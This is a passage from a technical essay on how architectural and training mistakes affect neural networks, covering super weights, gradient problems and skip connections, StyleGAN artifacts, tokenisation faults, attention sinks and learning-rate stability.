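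Yu and colleagues found that the super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large number. The product is enormous, and it persists through the rest of the model because each layer only adds to the running list. Without the super weight, the model puts far too much probability on punctuation and words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model chose "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the weight favored "the", at 9.0%. When they put the enormous number back by hand, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects. They found between one and six super weights in each model they list.

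An engineer would call such a weight a single point of failure and would normally try to remove it from the design, but this one was produced by training rather than put there by a designer. The weight does tolerate some changes, since accuracy rose very slightly when Yu and colleagues made it somewhat larger.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment by zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located in five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights in the smallest, OLMo-1B, raised its perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, zeroing two large weights had no measurable effect, so they conclude that super weights are not universal. This is weak evidence, because they chose those weights by size. Yu and colleagues had already shown that zeroing thousands of very large weights can be harmless, and they find super weights by looking for abnormal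 spikes in the model's signals instead.

Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, used a method closer to theirs on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. All but one of the models still wrote coherent text after losing their candidate super weights. The exception, Qwen3-MoE, produced strings of repeated symbols but still scored above chance on a multiple-choice test. According to Wesel, the right letter could remain the most probable of the four even when all four had become very improbable. Wesel also suggests that most of these models are sturdier because their training spreads the work evenly over the subnetworks, but has not tested this. The source is a company blog post about a handful of models, so it is at most a hint that architecture affects whether a single point of failure develops.

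Carlson and Doyle's theory explains only part of this. Developers do not normally train a language model to survive the loss of its parts, so under the theory it should be fragile to such losses. Super weights fit that expectation, but the removable layers do not. Training evidently leaves much spare capacity that a perfect optimiser would have used.

### Calculated margins and discovered tolerance

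Engineered systems are therefore not sturdier in general. A bridge survives a badly underestimated load but may not survive a force that nobody considered, and an optimal controller can fail because of an error of 0.01%. Faulty machines also do not reliably fail harmlessly, though Kruel's argument requires them to. Learned systems can absorb mistakes that would stop an ordinary program, but they can also depend on a single parameter out of seven billion.

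The remaining difference is when people learn how much error a design tolerates. A structural engineer can calculate before construction how wrong the load estimate may be, and a control engineer can calculate a gain margin from a controller's equations before it is built. Researchers learned how many layers Llama-2-70B could lose by removing them until its performance collapsed. Yu and colleagues could find a super weight only by running the finished model and looking for the spike. Compressing a model by rounding its weights works noticeably better when the super weight is kept exact. But the super weight's position differs between pretrained models, so researchers have to search each one.

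Engineers can calculate safety margins in advance only for errors that they have thought of and can express as a quantity, such as load or gain. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not account for the aerodynamic forces that brought it down. Theorists can calculate a few such margins for learned systems, such as the highest stable learning rate for a simple model. But errors in an objective have no natural scale, so nobody can build an AI system to tolerate three times the expected error in its goals. People who cite bridges when debating how to verify an AI system's values are asking for a calculation that does not yet exist.

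## When a wrong architecture stops learning and when it only costs efficiency

A designer can estimate the damage from one kind of architectural mistake before training starts. If every layer of a deep network multiplies the size of the signal passing through it by a gain g, L layers multiply it by g^L. With 100 layers, a gain of 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the original signal, and a gain of 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times larger. Mistakes that don't compound this way usually only increase the data or computing time that training needs.

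### Why gradients vanish or explode

The same multiplication affects the gradient. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) illustrates this with a network that has one neuron in each layer. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output, and at every layer it multiplies by the layer's weight and the slope of its nonlinear function. The first layer's gradient therefore contains the product of all these factors. If most of them are below 1, the gradient vanishes. The early layers then get no training signal from the data, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains, so they keep roughly their random starting weights. If most are above 1, the gradient explodes and the loss may blow up.

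A deep network with narrow layers can start training with very uneven gradients even if its average gain is right. *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (2018) proves that, in a common type of network with random weights, the variance of the gradients grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. That sum is 1 for a hundred layers of 100 neurons and 10 for a hundred layers of 10 neurons.

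### A deeper network that trained worse

By 2015 engineers could train networks with dozens of layers by choosing the spread of the random starting weights so that the gain began near 1, and by adding normalisation layers, which rescale the signal to a standard size. But He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that extra layers could still make a network worse. They trained "plain" networks, which simply stack layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A 56-layer network made more mistakes than a 20-layer one, and a 110-layer network had an error rate above 60%.

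The 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer network even on the photographs it had trained on, so overfitting cannot explain this. Gradient descent failed to find weights that would match the 20-layer network, although such weights existed. Copying the 20 trained layers into the larger network and setting the other 36 to pass their input on unchanged would make it exactly as accurate.

The same thing happened on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, and He and colleagues still saw the problem when they trained for three times as long. They then added skip connections, which add the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output. With these connections, which added no weights, going from 18 to 34 layers lowered the error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

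### How a skip connection preserves the signal

A block of layers with a skip connection computes

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)

where x_l is the block's input and F_l is whatever its layers compute. Two blocks in a row give x_2 = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1), and L blocks give

x_L = x_0 + Σ F_l(x_l)

The input reaches the end at full strength, because each block adds to it instead of multiplying it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derive what this does to the gradient:

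∂loss/∂x_0 = ∂loss/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_0 Σ F_l(x_l))

Because of the 1 in each block's derivative, the gradient at the output also reaches the first block at full strength, even when the weights in between are very small. The connection makes the copied solution easy to reach, since a block whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged.

To test the explanation, He and colleagues weakened the skip path. If every block multiplies the path by λ, the 1 in the formula becomes λ^L. Their 110-layer network has 54 blocks, so λ = 0.5 shrinks the direct signal to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size. The unmodified network had a test error of 6.61%. The network with λ = 0.5 failed, which they define as a test error above 20%. When they also halved the output of each block's layers, the network trained, but its test error was 12.35%.

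Another version put an adjustable gate on the skip path. The gates could learn to stay fully open, so the new network could represent every function that the original could. The error was 12.86% when the gates started half open and 6.91% when they started 99.75% open. Enlarging the model class made the network worse because good weights became harder to reach. The half-open gates still did better than fixed halving, presumably because training could open them and so correct part of the mistake.

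However, vanishing gradients may not explain why the plain networks of 2015 trained poorly. Those networks had normalisation layers, and He and colleagues checked that their gradients were a healthy size. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work. Skip connections can also fail to solve the problem completely. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse without skip connections and 1.51 times worse with them.

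A very deep network without skip connections is a mistake only when combined with ordinary starting weights. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), researchers used carefully designed starting weights to train such networks at 10,000 layers with no loss of performance.

### DeepSeek's wider skip path

Almost all large language models now have skip connections, and engineers who try to improve them can bring the old problem back. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) proposed widening the path to several parallel copies of the signal, which exchange information through learned weights. The aim was to escape a trade-off over where to put the normalisation layers. One position lets gradients vanish, and the other tends to make the outputs of deep layers too similar. With hyper-connections, a layer computes

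X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

Here X_l holds the copies, A_l combines them into one input for the layer, C_l distributes the layer's output among them, and B_l mixes them. By the last layer, the original signal has been multiplied by all the matrices B_l. Their product plays the same role as λ^L, and nothing in the original design keeps it near 1.

In *mHC*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues trained a language model with 27 billion weights and four copies of the signal. They measured how much the product could amplify a signal or a gradient, and found a peak of about 3,000, compared with 1 for an intact skip path. At around step 12,000, the loss suddenly rose and the gradients became unstable. No single layer has to be badly wrong to cause this, because an average gain of 1.143 per layer compounds to about 3,000 over 60 layers.

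The repair constrains B_l so that its entries are at least zero and every row and column adds up to 1. Suppose two copies hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 0.8 of its value and passes 0.2 to the other. They then hold 8.4 and 3.6, and the total is still 12. If each kept 0.9 and passed 0.2, the total would be 13.2, and it would grow by a tenth at every layer. The product of two matrices that meet the constraint also meets it, so the total stays fixed at any depth. The program rescales rows and columns in turn for 20 rounds, which meets the constraint only approximately. The amplification then peaked at about 1.6. The repaired design takes 6.7% longer to train than an ordinary skip path.

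The unstable model did not collapse. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, it scored 48.9, compared with 43.8 for a model with an ordinary skip path and 51.0 for the repaired model. Judged only by such scores, the unconstrained design would have looked like a success. These results come from the developers of the repair, but DeepSeek evidently trusts them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion weights that use the constrained version, and reports that training with the original hyper-connections was frequently unstable when many layers were stacked.

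Even with B_l constrained, C_l could still cause growth because its entries could be as high as 2. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, explains that entries above 1 can repeatedly amplify what the layers add. That model's developers lowered the limit from 2 to 1 over the course of training.

Hyper-connections can also work poorly when training is stable. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that the copies of the residual stream often exchange little information and that one carries most of the useful signal. The model then benefits little from the extra copies, even though it trains normally. Making the copies different from one another at the start of training improved performance, so the original design had been losing quality unnoticed.

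### Architectural changes that make little difference

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text with attention, which lets each token collect information from other tokens according to their relevance. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that, within the usual range of shapes, a transformer's loss depended on its number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation, but hardly on whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. This cannot hold for every shape, since a layer with two neurons can pass on only two numbers.

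*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) summarises results showing that a transformer's loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is the amount of computation. If a badly designed transformer follows the same law but wastes half its computation, its loss will be about 3.5% higher than it should be. If it wastes nine-tenths, its loss will be about 12% higher. The second design would need ten times as much computation to match the loss of an efficient one, even though the difference in loss looks tolerable.

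Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer's internal parts in the same program and found that most did not improve performance. Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer proposals on larger models. They compared each with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion weights, using the same data, settings and very nearly the same computation. They averaged the scores on 12 tests and trained the standard model three times to see how much the average varies by chance. After a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, two modifications were better than the standard model, five were worse, and the other twelve were not reliably different.

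Such comparisons cover only designs that experts expected to be improvements. They suggest that many designs similar to a good architecture work about as well, but they do not show that a carelessly chosen design would.

Even architectures proposed by experts can fail badly with only a small increase in loss. In ordinary attention, each token's weights on the others must add up to 1. Sigmoid attention drops this rule and sets each weight separately. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, a gap that 1.6 times as much computation would close under Kaplan's law. But its average test score was 32%, compared with 48% for the standard model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some tasks require looking up one particular earlier word, which is easier when attention can concentrate on a single token.

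### Replacing a built-in assumption with data

Research on image recognition shows the disadvantages of a less suitable architecture more clearly. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every part of a picture, so a filter trained to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. This reuse reflects an inductive bias, an assumption in the architecture that makes some functions easier to learn than others. A vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to combine them, has fewer such assumptions built in.

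The vision transformer's early lead over convolutional networks seems to have come largely from details of the older networks other than convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that it needed a quarter to half of the computation that 2015-style convolutional networks used to reach the same accuracy. Many researchers concluded that convolution was the wrong choice for very large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) then described a modernised convolutional network that did at least as well as a transformer of similar size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks for between 400 and 110,000 processor-core hours. After further training on ImageNet, these networks matched the published results for transformers trained with comparable computation, and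 the best reached 90.4% accuracy.

A plain multilayer perceptron has no built-in assumptions about images. Every neuron takes input from every number in the previous layer, so the network has to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained such networks at large scale, with pretraining on other images, and reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best 110-layer network of 2015 had reached about 94% after training only on CIFAR-10. Pretraining made up for the missing assumptions on these small pictures, but on a version of ImageNet, a harder task, the perceptrons reached only 58%, far behind convolutional networks.

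More data can make up for a perceptron's poor architecture because the gradient still reaches the weights. From photographs of cats in different positions, the perceptron can learn what a convolutional network assumes from the start, that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the image. It therefore needs more photographs and computing time. If an architecture makes the gradient vanish, the early layers learn almost nothing even from extra photographs, and the designer has to get the gradient to those layers with a skip connection or better starting weights.

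More data cannot help either if the gradient flows but the model class does not contain the function the task needs, as with the classifier that averages a photograph's colour.

### Whether scale widens or narrows the tolerance

Models trained on larger datasets can more easily do without a helpful assumption. *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) starts from the stronger hypothesis that such assumptions help when computation is scarce and hinder when it is plentiful. Smith and colleagues found that convolution was still competitive at their largest compute budget, which is evidence against the claim that these assumptions hinder when computation is plentiful.

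The inefficiency of a poor architecture can also grow with scale. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds and compared the computation they needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach a modest target and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. An LSTM has to fit everything it has read into its summary, which plausibly matters more as the remaining improvements depend on finer details of the text. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of computation, but that figure is uncertain because their models had fewer than 30 million weights.

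In the same experiments, smaller mistakes had a different effect: when Gundlach and colleagues replaced several modern parts of the transformer with their older versions, the loss of efficiency stayed about the same at every size they tested. Most of the individual changes they studied improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer predicts a factor of 21.7, while the measured total was 7.9. Several poor choices together may therefore reduce efficiency less than testing each one alone would suggest.

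Deeper networks are less tolerant of errors that compound from layer to layer. A gain of 1.01 per layer amplifies a signal 2.7 times over 100 layers and about 21,000 times over 1,000. The image networks showed a similar effect when He and colleagues replaced the unmodified skip connections with learned transformations. The replacement had earlier reduced the error slightly in a 34-layer network on ImageNet, but it nearly doubled the error in the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, from 6.61% to 12.22%. They saw similar problems in a 101-layer network on ImageNet.

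Zhao and colleagues retrained some of their designs at three billion weights to look for changes of this kind. Among the modifications that completed training, the seven that had looked promising in the smaller model still helped and the two harmful ones still hurt, with sigmoid attention's deficit growing from 16 points to 18. But three other modifications made the loss diverge. One was a partial version of hyper-connections that lacked some of the original design's mixing, so we can infer little about the original from this failure.

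Another was HybridNorm, one of the two clear improvements at the smaller size. When the model had 28 layers instead of 24, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with each of three random seeds. HybridNorm places some of the normalisation layers on the skip path, and Zhao and colleagues think this amplified the signal too much in the deeper model. Their evidence is indirect, because the gradients were of normal size shortly before the failure. A lower learning rate might have prevented it, but they kept the settings fixed. An engineer who tested only the smaller model would have had good statistical grounds for adopting HybridNorm.

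## Architectural mistakes that leave a working model with a defect

Some architectural mistakes produce a model that performs well overall but has one odd fault, often a side effect of how training compensated for the mistake. Training made up for the halved output in the one-weight model without leaving a visible trace, but in most of the systems below, people notice the compensation.

### Droplets in StyleGAN's pictures

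StyleGAN, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2018, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator network produces pictures, and its discriminator network learns to tell them from real photographs. The discriminator's output serves as the generator's training signal. StyleGAN's portraits were very lifelike, but most contained a small blob that looked like a drop of water. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) found that the blob was nearly always present in the generator's intermediate results, even when the final picture looked clean. This was puzzling because the discriminator should easily have detected such a consistent mark.

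"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traced the blob in StyleGAN's images to a normalisation step. The generator stores an unfinished picture as a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where some feature occurs. StyleGAN rescaled every map separately to a standard mean and spread, which erased information about how strong the maps were relative to each other.

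The generator can get around this by creating a blob. Suppose a map has 64 by 64 cells, and half of its 4,096 numbers are 0.1 and half are −0.1, because the feature should be faint. Normalisation divides them by their standard deviation, 0.1, so they become 1 and −1, just as they would for a strong feature. But if the generator sets a single cell to 64, the standard deviation rises to about 1, and the other numbers remain roughly 0.1 in size. The feature then stays faint everywhere except at the spike, which produces a droplet.

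Karras and colleagues offered this explanation as a hypothesis and tested it by replacing the normalisation. If a layer's inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, its output has a standard deviation of

σ = √(Σ w²)

where the sum runs over the weights that produce that output. Their new version, StyleGAN2, divides the weights by σ and never measures the map itself. A spike then has no effect on the scaling, and the droplets disappeared. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports the same droplets in a different image generator with the same kind of normalisation, which supports the diagnosis.

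The original StyleGAN generator had come to depend on its spikes. In about one picture in a thousand, the droplet failed to form and the picture was severely corrupted. Erasing the spikes inside a trained StyleGAN would probably have ruined most of its pictures.

### Fur that stuck to the screen

StyleGAN2 had another fault, visible mainly in animations. When a generated head turned, fine details such as hair and fur tended to stay at the same pixel positions while the face moved underneath. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed this in a still image by averaging many pictures generated from nearly the same input. Every detail should shift slightly from one picture to the next, leaving the average evenly blurred, but the fur stayed sharp.

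A convolutional generator applies the same filters everywhere, so in principle it has no information about where on the screen it is drawing. In practice, information about position entered through the edges of the picture, random noise added to each pixel, and aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a pixel grid is too coarse for the detail it carries. For example, enlarging a 4 by 4 grid to 8 by 8 by repeating each pixel leaves the old pixels visible as small blocks, which later layers can use to distinguish odd columns from even ones. Karras and colleagues found that training amplified even very faint positional signals and combined them into textures fixed to the screen.

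The repaired generator, StyleGAN3, has much stronger smoothing filters, a margin around the picture and no added noise. One test of the improvement compares shifting the generator's input with shifting its finished picture, which should give the same result. The score is in decibels, and each increase of 10 means a tenfold smaller squared difference. Removing the noise from a generator close to StyleGAN2 didn't help, as the score went from 16.2 to 15.8. But putting the noise back into the finished StyleGAN3 lowered the score from 63.0 to 24.5. The generator needs only one source of information about position, so removing one source achieves little while others remain. An engineer who removed the suspected causes one at a time would have wrongly ruled out the noise.

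The repair increased training time by 42% and did not fully remove the defect. Teeth still don't move with the head when it turns, perhaps because the discriminator, which Karras and colleagues left unchanged, gives higher scores to images with front teeth at certain positions.

### Background patches used as working memory

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture by a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that LOST, a program that finds objects using a vision model's patch tokens, had worked well with the model DINO but gave disappointing results with DINOv2, a strong later model from Meta. They found that about 2% of DINOv2's tokens had a norm (the overall size of the numbers in the list) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens were mostly in plain background areas,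 where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

Simple classifiers trained on single tokens showed that the large tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did. A classifier could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% of the time from a large one. However, on a test of recognising car models, one large token gave 85.2% accuracy and one ordinary token 10.8%. The model had evidently replaced the description of a dull patch with information about the whole picture. The design had given it nowhere else to put such information, apart from one token reserved for the final summary.

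Darcet and colleagues retrained the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch, and the large patch tokens disappeared. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved much the same without retraining. They found that fewer than ten neurons created the large tokens in OpenCLIP, and they redirected the output of these neurons to an added blank token. When they set the neurons to zero instead, the model's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%, because the model had come to rely on the large tokens, as StyleGAN had on its spikes.

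*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) disputes how much registers solve. It finds that they reduce the number of large tokens, but that large tokens are not the root cause of a broader fault, in which irrelevant background patches score highly as representatives of the picture's subject. It argues that this happens because pictures contain many background patches, and attention lets the model use them as a shortcut for representing the whole scene. This does not contradict Darcet and colleagues, who used "artefact" in a narrower sense. Designers still use registers. *ViT-5* (2026) includes them in an updated vision transformer, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses their contents in later tasks instead of discarding them.

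### Counting letters in "strawberry"

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges pairs common in a large collection of text. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, then applies the same merges in the same order to whatever a user types.

Suppose the merges, in order, are s+t, a+w, st+r, e+r, b+er, r+y and ber+ry. "Strawberry" in lower case starts as ten letters:

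- s t r a w b e r r y
- after s+t, a+w and st+r: str aw b e r r y
- after e+r and b+er: str aw ber r y
- after r+y and ber+ry: str aw berry

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives only an identification number for each token, and the numbers don't encode the letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned separately that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two. If it has learned only that "berry" contains an r, it will calculate 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Many models did answer two, though not necessarily for this reason.

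A model can compensate for the missing letters by memorising how each token is spelled during training, but it has to do this for many versions of the same word. Rabe and colleagues count 11 versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, which differ in details such as capitals and spaces. Small models memorise spellings badly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used models with about seven billion weights because models with about three billion could not spell single tokens accurately enough to study.

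Rabe and colleagues tested whether tokens cause errors with letters by training two models of about 0.8 billion weights on the same data in the same order. One of them also received information about the letters in each token. It counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model. Tokens are therefore part of the cause, but the model with letter information still got almost three in four counting questions wrong, and neither model could write any word backwards.

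Calling this a design error is also slightly unfair, because designers who choose tokens accept worse spelling in exchange for speed. A model that reads individual characters avoids the problem, but it has to process much longer sequences and so needs far more computation.

Current models handle the famous strawberry question much better. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that models failed at it "until recently". Models that reason in writing before they answer can spell a word out, which turns its letters into separate tokens that they can count. This process can be clumsy. In a transcript in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), the model first describes "strawberry" as an eight-letter word, then drops letters while spelling it, and reaches the correct count of ten only after several attempts. Rabe and colleagues add that recent models still made mistakes on small variations of the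 question in late 2025. They give only a few examples, which don't show how common these mistakes were and reveal little about models released since.

### Tokens that training hardly used

Some tokens, called glitch tokens, cause strange errors. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", which is a single token. When a user asks about it, the model describes a game about building forts. If the user types "fort awesome" instead, the model correctly describes a library of icons. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models.

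The usual explanation for glitch tokens is a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. A string that is common in the first but almost absent from the second gets a token that training hardly uses. Each token has its own list of weights, called an embedding, that the model looks up when the token appears. When a batch does not contain the token, the loss provides no information about how to change its embedding, so the embedding may stay close to its random starting values. This kind of glitch token results from too little training, unlike StyleGAN's droplets, which are a workaround the model learned.

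Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models without changing the models themselves, which suggests that these models could usually handle the text and that the fault lay in the particular token. A simpler repair, deleting the merge that creates the token, fixed only about 40%, broke other words and increased the total number of faulty tokens. For example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also prevents the tokeniser from building "Infrastructure".

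Glitch tokens still exist in current models, but their number depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues classify 11.9% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, as glitch tokens. They include any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters in, and they tested the model with its written reasoning turned off. Many of these tokens may be words that the model can use correctly but cannot spell. Tang and colleagues also mention reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they did not test either model.

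### Attention that piles up on the first token

In ordinary attention, a token gives each earlier token j a score z_j and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_m)

The output is the average of the tokens' values (the information each token contributes), weighted by a_j. Because the weights must add up to 1, some tokens must receive weight even if none of the earlier tokens is relevant. Trained models often put most of the weight on the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call this an attention sink.

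The first token can serve as a sink because training makes its value vector close to zero. Suppose it has a score of 6 and nine other tokens each have a score of 0. Since exp(6) is about 403, the first token gets 403/412 of the weight, or 98%, but contributes almost nothing to the output. The other nine share the remaining 2%, so the output is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses the general rule as a gate. The output is roughly (1 − a_0) times what attention to the other tokens alone would produce, where a_0 is the first token's weight. The sink therefore lets the model turn attention off, which the designers had not provided a way to do.

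*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this explanation on an artificial task in which the model should act only when a trigger appears. It proves that a simple softmax model must form a strong sink to do the task well. A model that replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1 did about as well without a sink. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) explains sinks as a result of training, which tends to concentrate a softmax's weights on one item anyway. Both explanations may be correct, and in both, softmax is the cause.

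Removing the sum-to-one rule is risky in a full language model, as the poor test scores of sigmoid attention showed. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept softmax and added a gate after it, which multiplies attention's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. In a model with 15 billion weights, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

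Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that could only vary between 0.5 and 1, so it could never turn attention off. The first token still received 45.1% of the attention, which is good evidence that the sink had been acting as a gate. But the restricted gate achieved almost half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than removing the sink, and they credit the extra nonlinear step.

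*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey from April 2026, discusses sinks as a consequence of standard attention. They are not obviously harmful in everyday use. Qiu and colleagues found that models with and without gates did about equally well on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the length they had been trained for. The gated models did better when the researchers extended both kinds to 128,000 tokens without further training. The researchers suspect that the sink cannot adjust to the altered position encoding, while the gate does not depend on that encoding.

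### What the usual scores showed

Most of the repairs barely changed a standard measure of quality, even when they greatly improved a measure aimed at the defect. The developers of the repairs supplied all of these figures:

| Repair | Standard measure | Measure aimed at the defect |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2's new scaling | FID: 4.40 to 4.39 | Droplets: in most pictures, then none |
| StyleGAN3's filters and other changes | FID: 3.79 to 3.67 | Consistency under shifts: 15.9 to 61.7 decibels |
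| Registers in DINOv2 | ImageNet accuracy: 84.3% to 84.8% | Object discovery with LOST: 35.3 to 55.4 |
| Letter information in a language model | Test loss: 2.912 to 2.897 | Letter counting: 12.6% to 27.4% |
| Gated attention | Long-text score at 32,000 tokens: 79.5 to 79.8 | Long-text score at 128,000 tokens: 31.7 to 58.8 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, using statistics that an image classifier computes from them. Lower is better. In 2019 Karras and colleagues showed two generators that both had an FID of 8.53, although one produced recognisable cats more often. They suggested that the classifier relies too much on texture and too little on shape.

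Engineers who kept only the changes that improved FID could even have missed the repair of StyleGAN2 and left the fur stuck to the screen. Halfway through the changes that led to StyleGAN3, Karras and colleagues had raised the consistency score from 19.5 to 30.6 decibels, but FID had worsened from 5.21 to 6.35. Only later changes brought FID down to 4.62.

A metric chosen to detect the defect can also be misleading. Adding registers also removed the large tokens from OpenCLIP, but its object-discovery score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training make the large tokens appear.

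## How far training settings can be wrong before training fails

For a simple loss, an engineer can calculate exactly how high the learning rate can go before training diverges. Suppose the loss is ½λ(w − w*)², where w* is the best value of the weight w and λ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is λ(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w_{t+1} − w* = (1 − ηλ)(w_t − w*)

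The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.2. At η = 0.19, every step multiplies the error by −0.9, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of it is left. At η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is about 117 times its starting size.

A learning rate that is too low does much less harm than one that is too high. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with two weights, in which the loss has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The steep direction limits the learning rate to 2/20 = 0.1, and the flat direction determines how long training takes. At a rate of 0.11, the error in the steep direction grows without limit. At 0.09, 50 steps reduce the error in the flat direction to about 0.9% of its original size.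 At 0.009, they reduce it only to 64%, so training takes longer.

### How networks adjust to the learning rate

The curvature of a neural network's loss changes during training. By the calculation above, training should break down if the curvature rises above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature usually reaches this limit and that training continues anyway. They trained networks on all of their examples at every step and measured the sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. In one small image classifier with η = 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the swings grew as the formula predicts. After about 215 steps the loss jumped. It then started falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed close to 200. Cohen and colleagues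 call this regime the edge of stability.

The swings themselves reduce the curvature, according to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), which develops this explanation from earlier work. In the loss ½yx², for example, x is the position across a valley and y is the valley's curvature, which training can also change. The slope with respect to y is ½x², so wide swings in x push y down. With η = 0.01, the limit on y is 200. If training starts at x = 1 and y = 210, the swings grow by up to a tenth at each step and reach about 15 after 35 steps, by which time y has fallen below 200. The swings then shrink towards zero, and y settles at about 189. In a real network, the sharpness would start rising again, for reasons that nobody has fully explained, and the cycle would repeat.

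A network therefore adapts to the learning rate its designer chose. When the 2021 experimenters cut the rate by a third partway through training, the sharpness rose until it reached the new, higher limit. A rate low enough to keep the sharpness from ever reaching the limit made training slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a higher one.

Unlike these experiments, ordinary training uses a small batch of examples at each step. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from over 100 runs. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training at several learning rates to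 see which made it diverge. Many runs were at the edge of stability, but runs with small batches were not, and others left it when the learning rate fell late in training.

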